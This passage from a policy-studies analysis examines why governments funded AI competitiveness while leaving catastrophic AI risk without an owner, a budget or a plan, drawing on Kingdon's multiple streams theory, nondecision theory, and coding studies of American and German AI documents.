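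California shows how an entrepreneur could use the opening. Alastair Mactaggart, a property developer, had begun a campaign in 2017 to put a privacy law to the state's voters, and spent millions of dollars of his own money. Facebook helped fund the opposition until the scandal broke. In June 2018 the legislature passed a privacy law in exchange for Mactaggart withdrawing his measure. The proposal, the signatures and the money were in place before the newspapers published anything. Congress held hearings on the same scandal but passed no general privacy law, because its members could not agree on one.

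The proposal was already law in Europe, where the European Union had adopted the General Data Protection Regulation in April 2016. It took effect in May 2018, two months after the scandal. One article gives people a qualified right not to be subject to important decisions made solely by a machine. Each member state had to have a regulator to enforce the regulation, although many of these offices still lacked the necessary money or legal powers. Campaigning lawyers filed complaints against large technology companies on the day it took effect.

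The scandals mostly made it politically riskier to oppose proposals that already existed. The British government announced its Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation in November 2017, four months before the Cambridge Analytica story, and European officials had already spent years negotiating the data regulation.

The policy stream also helps explain which rights got the most attention. Schiff's preliminary explanation is that privacy was prominent in American AI documents partly because people thought engineers could protect it, whereas reducing inequality would have challenged the values of those in charge. The COMPAS dispute fits this explanation, since the proof that two standards of fairness conflict meant no engineer could satisfy everybody.

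### Where catastrophic risk fell out

Nick Bostrom, Stuart Russell and the signatories of the 2015 open letter described catastrophic AI risk as a public problem, which makes them what the political scientist Åsa Knaggård calls problem brokers. But they had little of what usually persuades officials that a condition has become a problem.

No AI system had caused a disaster or come visibly close to one. When an experimental Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018, federal transport-safety investigators already had a category for the accident. They handled the case and drew lessons about test drivers, sensors and company procedures.

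Nor was there an accepted measure of the risk. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed machine-learning researchers in 2016, and the median respondent put the chance of an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as human extinction, at 5 per cent. Officials could not track that figure from month to month, as they do unemployment, and could easily dismiss it as guesswork. They could not get feedback either, because feedback comes from running programmes, and governments had none on the subject.

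AlphaGo's victory gave people worried about loss of control an event they could point to. Many experts had expected computers to need another decade to master Go, so the win could be used as evidence that capabilities might arrive sooner than anyone had planned for. The South Korean government, however, saw a reason to catch up. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) call this ambiguity, meaning that policymakers can understand the same issue in many ways, and much of agenda-setting consists of persuading them to focus on one image of it at the expense of others. In 2016 policymakers were familiar with AI as an economic issue but not as a loss-of-control risk.

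Even a convinced minister would have found little in the policy stream to adopt. The specialists worked at a handful of small institutes, and most had worked mainly on whether the danger was real and how engineers might reduce it. In February 2018 Miles Brundage and 25 co-authors published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, one of the more practical reports of the period. Its first recommendation, that policymakers should work closely with technical researchers, was sensible but not something a ministry could put into a bill.

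The more definite proposals tended to fail one of Kingdon's tests. In July 2017 Elon Musk told a meeting of American state governors that AI threatened civilisation and that the government should set up an agency to study the technology and then regulate it. Doug Ducey, the governor of Arizona, replied that he had spent his time in office cutting regulations and was surprised to hear someone propose rules before anybody knew what they were for. Musk had the money, fame and access expected of a policy entrepreneur, but his proposal was unacceptable to at least some of the governors, who also had no power to create a federal agency.

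Research funding passed all the tests because it was cheap, familiar and uncontroversial. The American government's 2016 report recommended research on longer-term capabilities. But the money could go into a general science programme without anyone becoming responsible for preventing a catastrophe.

The political stream was nearly empty. No party campaigned on the issue, no large membership group lobbied on it, and ministers had no reason to think they would lose votes by ignoring it. Even public interest might not have helped much. *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé, 2026) describes a 2024 study by Schiff that compared public attention to AI on social media with attention in Congress. Legislators' attention followed the public's when people discussed the economic side of AI, but not when they discussed its ethics.

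Because the streams run in parallel, an issue can lack all three at once, as catastrophic AI risk did in most capitals. The first obstacle still differed between countries. In Washington, the issue stalled in the problem stream because the council's technology committee did not think superintelligence called for much action yet. In London, ministers had accepted it as a problem by 2021, but it stalled in the policy stream because their strategy contained no developed proposal that would have needed a budget. Signé notes that Øvald's (2024) refinement of Kingdon's theory allows for this result. A first window may produce only a commitment, which a politician must then turn into policy by building a coalition. No British minister had done so by the end of 2022.

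The problem stream reflects which offices handled AI policy as well as what officials believed. Officials who do not recognise a problem will not act on it, as the belief explanation holds, but offices also choose what to measure. Business ministries counted start-ups because start-ups were their job, and nobody had the job of counting signs that people might lose control of AI. The lack of an indicator was therefore partly a result of ministries' remits. Neither remits nor beliefs explain why there had been no disaster.

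### What it means to own an issue

Competitiveness also had an owner that wanted the issue. Political scientists developed the idea of issue ownership for parties, and Petrocik (1996) gave it its standard form in *Issue Ownership in Presidential Elections, with a 1980 Case-Study*. A party owns an issue when voters think it can handle the problem better than its rivals can, usually because it has worked on the problem for a long time. American voters have tended to trust Democrats more on welfare and Republicans more on defence. Petrocik expected candidates to emphasise the issues on which they had the advantage. In his theory, campaigns change which problems voters have in mind when they choose, but rarely change how competent voters think a party is.

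Some issues, such as the state of the economy and the country's security, have no permanent owner. *Issue Ownership and Presidential Campaigning, 1952-2000* (Petrocik et al., 2003) calls these "performance issues", on which a candidate can claim credit for good times or blame the other side for bad ones. Catastrophic AI risk was unpromising both as an owned issue, because no party had a record of dealing with it, and as a performance issue, because it is hard to claim credit for a disaster that has not happened.

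Issue ownership means something quite different for ministries than for political parties. A party's claim to an issue rests on the opinion of voters. Its reputation lasts for decades, and it wants voters to think about the issue, though in opposition it can own the issue without being able to do anything about it. A ministry's claim rests on law or a decision by the head of government, and on other offices accepting it. A prime minister can move the subject to another department overnight. Ownership usually gives a ministry staff, money and a say in what other offices propose, and the ministry may prefer that nobody outside notices its work.

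Petrocik's evidence about elections therefore cannot show that ministries behave like parties. Selective emphasis is the part of his theory most likely to apply to them. A business department that owns AI will tend to talk about the parts of AI on which it has something to offer, for much the same reasons that a candidate might prefer to discuss defence rather than welfare. Its ownership may also lead other departments to assume that it is dealing with every problem AI might cause, including problems it has no means of dealing with. This side effect has no close parallel among parties.

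The two senses of ownership can reinforce each other. Signé describes five propositions that Cairney and Zahariadis drew up to make multiple streams easier to test. One is that an issue does better when the governing party owns it. A government that wants a reputation for economic competence will welcome advice from its business department that AI is an economic issue, and the department will be pleased to be asked. Catastrophic risk can then get very little of their time even if neither dismisses it.

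### Who describes the issue first

In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones offered a reason why an early owner's description of an issue might last. A policy image is the way people generally understand an issue. A venue is a body with authority to decide on it, such as a committee, court or agency. A policy monopoly exists when a small group controls both the main venue and the accepted image, so outsiders have trouble getting in and little reason to try.

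American nuclear power was one of Baumgartner and Jones's main cases. In the proposal for the book, *The Politics of Disequilibrium*, they recalled that in 1955 Americans expected "atoms for peace" to produce electricity "too cheap to meter" (Baumgartner and Jones 1991). Two decades later, Americans thought nuclear power was dangerous and its promoters devious. In the early period, the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and a single joint committee of Congress oversaw the commission. People who saw reactors chiefly as a danger had few places to raise their objections. From the late 1960s, opponents took their case to licensing hearings, courts, state governments and other congressional committees. Each new venue let them present nuclear power as dangerous to another audience, and as that view spread, more venues had a reason to get involved. Congress broke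 up the commission in 1974 and stripped the joint committee of its powers a few years later.

*Punctuated-Equilibrium Theory* (True, Jones and Baumgartner, 2006) generalised from such cases. Most policy areas are stable most of the time, with occasional large changes. This differs from Kingdon's picture of "softening up", in which specialists slowly get people used to an idea. Cairney and Jones explain that, for Baumgartner and Jones, a radical proposal may need much less softening up if it reaches a venue with no commitment to existing policy.

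If that is right, it supports the location explanation. A civil-emergencies office had no growth strategy to protect, so it might have taken up a proposal on catastrophic AI risk that an industry ministry would have needed years to accept. Still, opponents of nuclear power could point to existing reactors and had the support of a large movement. People who worried about loss of control of AI could have gone to another venue between 2016 and 2022, but they would have had no accident to cite, no measure of the problem and few supporters.

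Groups outside the industry and digital ministries could also influence AI policy. Governments held public consultations, rights groups answered them, and the European Commission moved within three years from promoting AI to proposing a law about its dangers. But the ministries that held AI policy early were able to define it first as a policy issue, and later arrivals had to argue with that definition or add to it. Rights advocates mostly added to it, and officials presented trustworthy AI as something that would sell. The claim that AI might kill people on a vast scale was much harder to add to a plan for developing more AI.

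The way an issue is described can also affect which institution handles it. Cairney and Jones cite research on the European Union, where it was often unclear which Commission department was responsible for a subject, and whoever framed the issue first could use that framing to claim it. Something similar seems to have happened with AI, which several governments gave to industry ministries partly because they already thought of it as an industry.

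### Could multiple streams have been wrong?

The multiple streams framework can be fitted to either outcome after the fact, so it doesn't explain why governments paid for competitiveness and neglected catastrophic risk. Someone who already knows that they did can find all three streams present for competitiveness and absent for catastrophic risk. If the British government had set up a £100 million programme on catastrophic AI risk in 2018, the same person could have called the 2015 open letter a focusing event, Bostrom a policy entrepreneur and the new industrial strategy a policy window.

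Reviews of the research suggest that this is a real weakness. Cairney and Jones drew on a survey by Michael Jones and colleagues, who found 1,933 works since 2000 that cited Kingdon's theory. Only 311 of them seriously applied it, and 39 of those stated clear hypotheses. About 88 per cent of the 311 were qualitative. Cairney and Jones then read 41 articles, most of them from a list that a leading supporter of the theory had compiled, and found that three of them tested hypotheses.

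In one of those few tests, Michael Howlett found that policy windows in Canada opened far more often on a regular schedule, such as after elections, than at random. In another, Scott Robinson and Warren Eller surveyed people involved in preventing school violence in Texas and found that the same people defined the problem and proposed the solutions, which fits poorly with Kingdon's theory that problems and solutions develop in separate streams. Catastrophic AI risk seems closer to the Texas case than to Kingdon's theory. The researchers who warned about it were largely the ones who proposed what to do, so an official who distrusted the warning had few other people to get a proposal from.

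The research has since grown and improved somewhat. Zohlnhöfer and Herweg cite reviews that found 645 articles applying the framework between 2000 and 2022, and they think scholars now define its terms more consistently. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity* (2024), still worry that Kingdon's metaphors lead people to use the same words for different things. Zohlnhöfer and Herweg also quote a general hypothesis that the agenda is more likely to change if a policy window opens, the streams are ready and an entrepreneur promotes the change. Because this hypothesis is probabilistic, no single case can refute it. They also warn against story-telling and confirmation bias, especially in case studies, and this warning applies to a comparison of three AI problems.

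A different criticism may be more damaging here. *The garbage can model*, a handbook chapter on the theory Kingdon started from, distinguishes why an item reaches the agenda at a particular moment from why it gets there at all. The garbage can model is better at explaining the first. Why catastrophic AI risk hardly came up for decision in six years is a question of the second kind, and it has more to do with lasting features of government, such as remits, budgets and the experts whom officials trust.

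Even so, multiple streams yields predictions that AI policy could have contradicted. One is that expert warnings alone, with no focusing event and no accepted indicator, will not lead a government to give catastrophic AI risk an owner, a budget and a plan. Dozens of governments wrote AI strategies between 2016 and 2022, and ministers could have used any of them to do this. A single clear exception would have counted against the prediction. None of the governments whose early policies are discussed above provided one, though Britain came closest. This record is consistent with the prediction, but it would look the same if officials had simply thought the danger was not real.

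The other prediction is that when something does draw attention to the risk, governments will act within months, even if the scientific evidence has changed little, and their first measures will be ones that specialists had already worked out, as happened with privacy in California. The policy window of 2023 was a chance to test this. If ministers had responded with nothing new, or with measures that no specialist had ever proposed, that would have been evidence against Kingdon's account.

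## How to tell the effect of location from the effect of belief

The location and belief explanations account about equally well for a government AI strategy that never mentions catastrophic risk, so the omission is poor evidence for choosing between them. A researcher needs evidence that would be common if one explanation were true and rare if the other were.

### Decisions that nobody made

In the 1960s, political scientists argued over who held power in American towns, and many studied important decisions to see whose wishes prevailed. Bachrach and Baratz (1963), in *Decisions and Nondecisions*, objected that this method missed grievances that never came up for decision. In their account, a non-decision occurs when a community's dominant values, accepted rules and power relations stop a grievance from becoming an issue that somebody has to decide. This differs from deciding not to act.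 A cabinet committee that discusses and rejects a proposal for an office on AI risk has made a decision, and its minutes may give reasons. If nobody ever puts the proposal to the committee, there are no minutes to show what its members believed.

Bachrach and Baratz took an example from Vidich and Bensman's study of a small town they called Springdale. The school administrators had serious grievances, but rural values prevailed, few of the town's leaders were professionals, and by tradition it settled every question by unanimous vote. The administrators kept their complaints to themselves, although nobody had ever ruled against them. Anyone who read only the voting record would have thought the schools were content. Nor would the record show the concern of an industry official who worries about loss of control of AI but says nothing because they expect no support.

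Critics asked how anyone could study something that did not happen. Bachrach and Baratz replied that a researcher can observe both the suppressed issue and the pressures that suppress it. The social theorist Steven Lukes, in *Power* (2021), discusses harder objections, including Nelson Polsby's that infinitely many things fail to happen in any town, and outsiders who pick out a few as significant may only be recording their own preferences. Polsby was willing to count outcomes that a significant number of people in the community wanted and did not get. Catastrophic AI risk probably passes that test, since thousands of people signed the 2015 open letter and MIRI asked the White House for much more than it got.

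Raymond Wolfinger's objection is more troublesome here. When people don't do what a researcher's theory says they would do if left to themselves, either somebody has exercised power over them or the theory is wrong, and Wolfinger saw no way to tell which. Someone who is sure that any sensible official would have acted on the danger from AI will be inclined to blame the department when an official does nothing, even though that official might have done nothing in any department.

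Debnam (1975), in *Nondecisions and Power*, complained that the concept of nondecisions mixed up covert control with a general bias in the way a community works. The same confusion is possible with AI strategies. A minister who quietly has a paragraph on catastrophe removed is doing something very different from a drafting team that never thinks of writing one.

### Why Gary waited until 1962

Matthew Crenson's 1971 book on air pollution, which Lukes describes at length, is the best-known attempt to answer these critics. Crenson asked why some American cities took much longer than others to make dirty air a political issue. He first showed that neither the amount of pollution nor the make-up of the population fully explained the difference. He then compared two neighbouring Indiana cities that were equally polluted and had similar populations. East Chicago passed a clean-air law in 1949,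 while Gary did not act until 1962.

One company, US Steel, had built and dominated Gary, which also had a strong party organisation. East Chicago had several steel companies and no strong party when it passed its pollution law. Crenson argued that US Steel's reputation for power was enough to keep pollution from becoming an issue in Gary for years, because people anticipated how the company would react. Its executives rarely intervened. One campaigner recalled that they would agree pollution was terrible and then do nothing either way, which left the campaigners with nobody to fight.

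Two cities can differ in many ways, so Crenson also used interviews with political leaders in 51 cities. Pollution tended to do badly as an issue where industry had a reputation for power, and also where business development was a local concern. Crenson concluded that campaigners who promote one issue may push other issues off the agenda. Something similar could happen inside a ministry whose AI team works mostly on growth.

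Lukes draws two requirements from Crenson's study. A researcher who blames inaction on some cause must give reasons to think that people would otherwise have acted, and must identify how the cause stopped them. Crenson met the first requirement fairly easily, because people would generally rather not be poisoned, at least if clean air does not mean losing their jobs, and because similar people in other cities had acted sooner. For the second, he had the evidence about US Steel.

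The first requirement is harder to meet for AI. Officials disagreed about whether the danger was real, so a researcher cannot assume that they would have acted if free to do so. There is also no obvious comparison case like East Chicago, because most governments gave AI to similar ministries, leaving few cases in which officials with similar opinions worked under very different remits. The second requirement is easier to meet, because a remit can plausibly block action through attention, incentives, tools and recruitment, but a researcher would still need evidence that it did.

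### What would separate the two

Evidence of private worry would favour location. For example, officials might have written to colleagues at the time that they feared losing control of AI but lacked the authority and money to act. Van der Heijden and Kuipers (2026), in *Overlooking the obvious?*, found something similar in a Dutch scandal, using testimony that officials gave to parliament under oath. The tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare-benefit fraud and often made them repay everything they had received. In 2014 some of its officials, uncomfortable with the results, wanted to reclaim only the contributions that parents had failed to pay. Their concerns led to talks with the social affairs ministry, but the rule did not change. Allegedly, nobody explicitly told the minister about the talks.

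Nathan and Hyams (2021), in *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*, interviewed people in AI and biotechnology policy who doubted existing safeguards and described incentives and turf battles that hindered better ones. Notes written at the time are better evidence than later recollections, because once a subject becomes important, officials have a reason to remember worrying about it.

If a body with a broad remit considered a risk and rejected it, that would be evidence for the effect of belief. A team that assesses every kind of national emergency cannot easily dismiss a catastrophe as somebody else's job. If its members examine loss of control of AI and conclude that it is too unlikely to plan for, that belief is the natural explanation for what they do next. Their stated reasons still need checking, because if they reject the subject on the grounds that the digital department already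 deals with AI, the rejection is evidence for the effect of location.

Changes over time may be more informative than either, as long as only one thing changes. Suppose ministers become convinced that the danger is real while AI stays in the same department. If the department then finds money and draws up a plan, its remit cannot have been much of a barrier. If it carries on as before, the remit probably was a barrier. Now suppose a government moves AI to its emergency planners while opinions stay the same. Action after the move would support the location explanation, and continued inaction would support the belief explanation. McConnell and 't Hart (2019), in *Inaction and public policy*, recommend this kind of research, along with comparisons of how different jurisdictions respond to the same problem. Cases where only one thing changes will be scarce, because governments often reorganise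 responsibility for a subject when they have changed their minds about it.

### An example with invented numbers

Bayes' rule gives a way to say how much a piece of evidence should change someone's mind:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence if location is right ÷ probability of the evidence if belief is right).

The probabilities in this example are invented. Suppose the two explanations are equally likely at first, and that an AI strategy would be silent about catastrophe with probability 0.90 if location is right and 0.85 if belief is right. The likelihood ratio is about 1.06, so a silent strategy would raise the probability of the location explanation from 50 to about 51 per cent.

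Now suppose that a body with a broad remit examines the danger and rejects it. The assumed probability of this is 0.2 if the location explanation is right, since some people will sincerely reject the danger even then, and 0.7 if the belief explanation is right. The ratio is 0.2 ÷ 0.7, or about 0.29, so the probability of the location explanation falls from 50 to 22 per cent. If private notes then turn up in which officials worry that they cannot act, and such notes are three times as likely under the location explanation as under the belief explanation, the probability rises to 46 per cent.

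Collecting more weak evidence helps little if it all has a common source. If all of the twenty or so national AI strategies published by 2019 were silent, and each silence counted separately, the ratio would be 1.06 raised to the twentieth power, or about 3.1, and the probability of the location explanation would rise to 76 per cent. But governments read one another's strategies and drew on many of the same experts, so the twenty silences may be little stronger as evidence than one.

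### Other reasons for doing nothing

The calculation also assumes that exactly one of the two explanations is true. But at least three others, industry lobbying, public indifference and a lack of workable measures, would also make silence likely.

McConnell and 't Hart divide inaction into five types according to what drives it, so an issue may be missing from a document for any of several reasons. In calculated inaction, policymakers have weighed the issue and chosen to wait, perhaps for better evidence, which often fits the belief explanation. Inadvertent inaction comes from the blind spots of people and institutions, which fits the location explanation well. Ideological inaction comes from convictions about what governments should leave alone, so an official might think the danger is real but still want companies to handle it. Inaction is imposed when policymakers expect powerful people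 or institutions to block them, and reluctant when they lack the money or tools. They warn that people often dispute which motive explains a given case.

A company can influence officials without lobbying them. In Gary, US Steel got much of what it wanted without asking, so officials may have feared offending AI companies even if no letters from those companies turn up. One check is whether governments with few AI developers to offend did more about the risk than other governments.

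Public indifference could matter for a reason Crenson gave about clean air. The costs of controlling pollution fell on a few companies, which had good reason to resist, while the benefits were spread thinly over everybody. The benefits of preventing an AI catastrophe are spread even more widely, and many of the people who would gain have not been born. Still, governments prepare for some dangers that voters seldom think about, so anyone who blames indifference would have to explain why governments treated this danger differently.

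A third possible explanation, that no workable measures existed, is hard to separate from location and belief. Officials may have believed that nothing could be done because their ministry had limited powers. But if nothing useful could be done, they were right, and an emergency-planning office full of convinced officials would also have failed. A researcher can check whether the measures that governments eventually adopted had been available all along.

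### When the office shapes the opinion

Location and belief are hard to separate even without these rivals, because an office can affect what its staff think through the people it recruits and the advisers it consults. Van der Heijden and Kuipers describe how this can happen using Herbert Simon's idea of "decision premises", the things people in an organisation take as given when they decide. These premises come from formal goals, the division of work, and reporting lines. New staff learn which questions count, and when nobody intervenes, colleagues take that as a sign that nobody needed to.

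The result can be hard to classify, as in the other Dutch case, gas extraction in the province of Groningen. In 1993 an advisory committee reported that extraction could cause earthquakes but forecast that they would be mild, based on limited observations. State officials and their commercial partners, Shell and Exxon, gladly accepted the forecast and saw no reason to investigate further. The overriding aim of gas policy was to maximise profit. After a stronger earthquake in 2012, the head of the state mines inspectorate urged the economics ministry to stop extraction as quickly and completely as possible. The minister ordered more research, and extraction rose substantially in 2013 and 2014.

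The officials of 1993 may well have believed that the earthquakes would be harmless, and their goals explain why they were so easily satisfied. The inspectorate, which had a different job, reached a more alarming conclusion in 2012, but after new analysis, so evidence mattered as well as responsibilities. Van der Heijden and Kuipers chose both cases because the inaction was obvious. That suits their aim of building a theory, but it doesn't show how often ministries with similar goals respond to warnings.

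For AI, then, a sincere statement of disbelief is weaker evidence against location than it looks. The body with a broad remit in the invented example might have taken its technical advice from the industry ministry's usual experts. Rejection would then be more likely under the location explanation, say 0.5 instead of 0.2, and observing it would lower the probability of that explanation only to 42 per cent. Comparing only officials with the same opinions would also mislead a researcher, because it would leave out any effect their offices had on those opinions.

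Lukes (2012) distinguishes two views of power, one as keeping issues off an agenda and the other as shaping what people want, and asks how anyone could tell real agreement from agreement that power has produced. In his longer book he suggests watching how people behave when the pressure on them lifts, as it did in Czechoslovakia in 1968. For AI policy, one could check whether officials changed their stated opinion of the danger after moving to another department or leaving government. If they did not, something besides their former office was probably sustaining their view.

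### Why there may be no percentage

The neglect cannot be divided into a share due to location and a share due to belief, such as 60 and 40 per cent, if governments act only when they have both an owner for the risk and conviction about it. An owner here is a body whose remit clearly includes catastrophic AI risk. Conviction means that the people who control money and powers think the danger is real enough to act on.

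Suppose a government will act on AI only if an office is responsible for it and ministers are convinced that it matters. If the government starts with neither, the first change has no effect and the second leads it to act. The second change then appears to deserve all the credit, even though the order is arbitrary. Averaging over the two orders would credit each cause with half, but that split comes from the averaging and would be the same for every such government.

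Lukes, writing about power, thinks that if two people each do enough to make a third change course, it is pointless to ask which of them produced the change. Similarly, in a government with neither an owner for AI policy nor conviction about it, either lack is enough to prevent action, so neither can be singled out as the cause.

Giving each cause a share of the outcome would make sense if their effects added up. Suppose, with invented figures again, that an owner alone led a government to spend £10 million, conviction alone led it to spend £30 million, and both together led it to spend £40 million. A quarter of the spending would then be due to the owner. If both together led it to spend £100 million, the extra £60 million could not be assigned to either cause separately. Crenson found an interaction between causes in his 51 cities. A strong party organisation generally held the pollution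 issue back, but improved its chances where industry had a great reputation for power.

A more useful question is which condition was missing in which government. The table has a cell for each combination.

| | Conviction | No conviction |
|---|---|---|
| **Owner** | | |
| **No owner** | | |

A government's action should be measured by the money it committed and the plans it made. Having an owner for AI policy cannot count as action, because it is one of the two causes being compared. If a government believed AI mattered but had no owner for it and did nothing, location made the difference. If it had an owner but lacked that belief and did nothing, belief made the difference. A government that acted with only one of the two would show that action does not always need both.

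## What official AI documents put first

The absence of catastrophic AI risk from a strategy is weak evidence about why officials neglected it. Several researchers have therefore studied what officials discussed instead, using large collections of strategies, speeches and debates. The location explanation would gain support if offices in the same government each described AI in terms of their own work. The same economic emphasis in every office and country would fit either explanation.

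Researchers can measure what an AI strategy emphasizes by labeling the subject of every paragraph, having a second person check the labels, and counting them. The counts don't show why officials emphasized a subject. An official may write about jobs because she thinks they matter most, because her minister does, or because the finance ministry pays for them. The counts also can't distinguish a paragraph that somebody deleted from one that nobody wrote. For that, a researcher would need the drafts and the comments that departments exchanged, which governments rarely release.

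### Sixty-three American documents

Schiff took his 63 federal documents from AI.gov, where the White House's National AI Initiative Office had listed what it considered the key strategic documents on AI. The list had 66 from 2016 to 2020, but one was a duplicate and two hardly discussed AI. The rest, mostly written by executive agencies, ran to about 2,300 pages. Schiff coded more than 4,100 paragraphs for the problems, solutions, events and frames they contained. For most percentages he gave every document equal weight, so that a few long reports would not dominate the results.

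He found 274 mentions of focusing events, a term he used more loosely than Kingdon did, to include technical advances as well as disasters. He classed nearly 96 per cent of them as traditional, meaning technical progress, victories at games such as chess and Go, adoption of AI by companies and agencies, military and geopolitical developments, and experts' concerns. The rest were protests, scandals and disasters. Officials mentioned these in only 10 documents, although newspapers had reported wrongful arrests, biased hiring programs and self-driving car crashes.

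Schiff put experts' concerns in the traditional group, so a passage about a scientist who feared human extinction would have raised the 96 per cent figure. The figure alone therefore doesn't show that such passages were rare. Schiff separately found that the concerns about advanced AI raised publicly by the physicist Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk were "hardly present" in the documents, despite heavy press coverage.

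Schiff's results on frames depend on how one counts. Officials used an innovation frame, about growth and productivity, in 59 documents, an ethics frame in 57 and a geopolitical frame in 37. But innovation was the most frequent frame in 40 documents, ethics in 12 and geopolitics in 4, and the other seven had no clear leader.

Officials nearly always mentioned ethics but seldom discussed it at length. They tended to put it in introductions and mission statements, or far down a list of priorities. When they explained why it mattered, they often gave practical reasons. Officials at the Department of Commerce wrote in 2020 that people who suspected a system of bias might be slower to adopt it. Officials at Homeland Security noted that public trust would protect the department's reputation. Schiff (2022) called the attention to social and ethical issues "partially superficial" in *Setting the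 Agenda for AI*, the doctoral dissertation that contains a version of this study.

Schiff coded all the documents himself and recoded some to check his consistency, but nobody else coded them independently. Occasional coding errors would probably not change the main result, since the two frames would be tied only if he had mistaken ethics for innovation in 14 documents. Someone who drew the line between the frames differently might get a different result, especially for passages about trust, which Schiff treated as a mixture of both.

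### Where catastrophic risk would show up

Schiff's list of policy problems is more useful here than his frames, which did not include one for catastrophe, although the list divides the subject among several labels. He kept the 16 problems that came up more than once per document on average, or more than 63 times in all, and together these had 4,689 mentions. Artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most kinds of mental work, fell below the threshold, so officials raised it as a problem at most once for every 75 or so mentions of the problems on the list. The most common problem was the need to realise AI's benefits, or the danger of missing out.

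"Value alignment" was on the list, but Schiff grouped it with fairness, inequality, civil rights and vulnerable populations, and the five together accounted for only about 16 per cent of mentions. The share that concerned loss of control was no higher than that and was probably lower. AI researchers generally use "value alignment" to mean getting a system to pursue what people want, but an official could also use it to mean keeping AI consistent with American values, which President Trump promised to protect in his 2019 order.

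Misuse, the other half of catastrophic AI risk, had its own label, "misuse and hostile actors". That label would cover a paragraph about ordinary hacking as well as one about terrorists designing a pathogen. Schiff's numbers are therefore better evidence that officials seldom wrote about loss of control than that they overlooked catastrophic misuse.

He may also have missed some references to either, because he generally left out footnotes and appendices. In 2018, the European Commission's staff cited the Asilomar principles only in a footnote. The sample is a more serious limitation. The documents were chosen by the office responsible for AI policy, which sat inside the White House science office, so an emergency plan that mentioned AI was unlikely to be listed and a classified one could not be.

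### How broad aims became narrow

Schiff offered three explanations for why officials praised ethics in general terms but took much less specific action on it. Each can be extended to catastrophic risk, though he did not have that in mind.

One possible explanation is value acceptability, meaning that officials may have avoided measures that went against prevailing American attitudes to technology and markets. Proposals for redistributive taxes or a stronger social safety net were so rare that Schiff dropped them from his count of solutions. A rule that developers must prove an advanced system safe before building it would have met similar resistance, as Musk did when he asked the governors for regulation. McConnell and 't Hart call this ideological inaction, and it doesn't fit neatly under either the location or the belief explanation.

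Technical feasibility is closer to the belief explanation. Officials preferred problems that engineers seemed able to fix. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology reported wide agreement that AI standards should take account of ethics, but the agency was unsure how to do this or whether the science was ready. The same doubt applied even more to controlling systems that nobody had yet built.

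The most important explanation here is institutional constraint. Schiff noticed that ethical aims were most prominent in documents written for the whole government and became narrower when single agencies applied them. In his example, officials at the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which regulates car safety, could comfortably deal with crashes and hacking in self-driving cars because these resembled work they already did, but they had no comparable way to deal with inequality across society. Military officials likewise turned ethics into questions about civilian casualties and whether operators could trust an autonomous weapon.

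An aim can disappear in this way without anyone rejecting it. Suppose the White House asks every agency to consider the social effects of AI. The road-safety agency's staff ask what that means for cars and answer with the hazards they have engineers and data for. If the request had included loss of control, the agency would probably have turned it into a question about faulty driving software. Every agency could do its job well without any of them dealing with the original concern.

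Schiff also compared high-priority government-wide documents with those from particular sectors, and concluded that the comparison "tentatively supports" this account. The caution is justified, because a statement of national principles will be broader than a plan for road vehicles even if the agency's staff have no blind spots. A more convincing test would follow one White House instruction through a dozen agencies and check whether each dropped the parts outside its remit.

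Narrowing is also hard to apply to catastrophic risk, because it explains how an aim shrinks on its way down from the White House, and there was very little at the top to narrow. Artificial general intelligence missed the threshold across the whole collection, including the government-wide documents. The council's 2016 report did discuss superintelligence, but the council's technology committee set the matter aside before any agency could.

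Schiff found that some defence and intelligence bodies wrote about ethics with unusual force, which complicates the idea that security offices would have handled AI policy better. Air Force officials warned in 2019 that AI "is not the solution to every problem". Armed forces already have lawyers and rules for deciding when killing is lawful, so this attention to ethics is less surprising than it sounds. It is also another sign that security officials concentrate on dangers they already know.

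### Congress and the tweeting public

Officials might have emphasised growth because voters did. *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff 2024), the study that Signé describes, tested whether public discussion of AI came before legislators' discussion or moved together with it. Schiff collected about 4.9 million Twitter messages from 2017 to 2019 tagged #AI, 1,477 messages about AI from members of Congress, and 5,773 *New York Times* articles. He used keyword lists to sort these into innovation, ethics and international competition, and a text could count under more than one heading.

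The main test compared weekly totals with a statistical model that allows for trends. When public messages rose by one standard deviation (a measure of typical variation), Congress posted about 1.5 more messages that week than its average of 6.7.

| Subject of the messages | Rise in Congress's messages | Could it easily be chance? |
|---|---|---|
| AI in general | 22% | No |
| Innovation | 20% | No |
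| Ethics | 13% | Yes |
| Competition | 4% | Yes |

Congress's messages had little influence on the public's, since a similar rise in them was associated with only about 2 per cent more messages from the public. A second model, which included the newspaper and covered effects over the following weeks, gave much the same pattern.

These results don't establish that legislators ignored the public on ethics. The estimate of 13 per cent is fairly large but based on few messages from Congress, so the true effect could be substantial or nil. Schiff also warns that an outside event might have prompted both groups to post. People who use the hashtag #AI are an unrepresentative sample of the public, probably with many enthusiasts and people who work in the industry.

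The ethics frame went from appearing in almost none of Congress's AI messages to about half in three years, while among the public it rose only from 5 or 6 per cent to 8. Something other than the public on Twitter must have moved legislators, perhaps rights groups, scandals or their own staff. Over the whole period, legislators used the ethics frame 413 times and the innovation frame 417 times, a much more even balance than in the federal documents. Tweets are hard to compare with those documents because they commit nobody to anything. Still, politicians in the same country at much the same time could plainly discuss AI in different terms from the executive agencies. Schiff did not measure catastrophe as a frame, and he notes that "AI safety" became a popular one only later.

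### German ministries and their own subjects

Germany allows a closer look at whether ministries describe AI in terms of their remits. In *Defining artificial intelligence as a policy problem*, Lemke, Trein and Varone (2024) studied the German debate from late 2017 to late 2019, the year before and the year after the government adopted its AI strategy. They coded 6,421 statements: 2,081 from parliament, 3,762 from a public consultation on the strategy and 578 from two national newspapers. For each statement, they recorded who made it and which established policy field, such as health or education, the speaker connected with AI. They then mapped these connections as a network and identified the strongest ones.

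Newspapers were the only place where Lemke and colleagues could observe all the ministries. The health and transport ministries spoke about AI only in connection with their own fields. The justice ministry, which was also responsible for consumer protection, spoke mostly about civil rights. The labour and economics ministries discussed a wider range of topics, as Lemke and colleagues had expected of ministries that led the drafting of the strategy. The research ministry also led the drafting but, to the researchers' surprise, concentrated on the economy.

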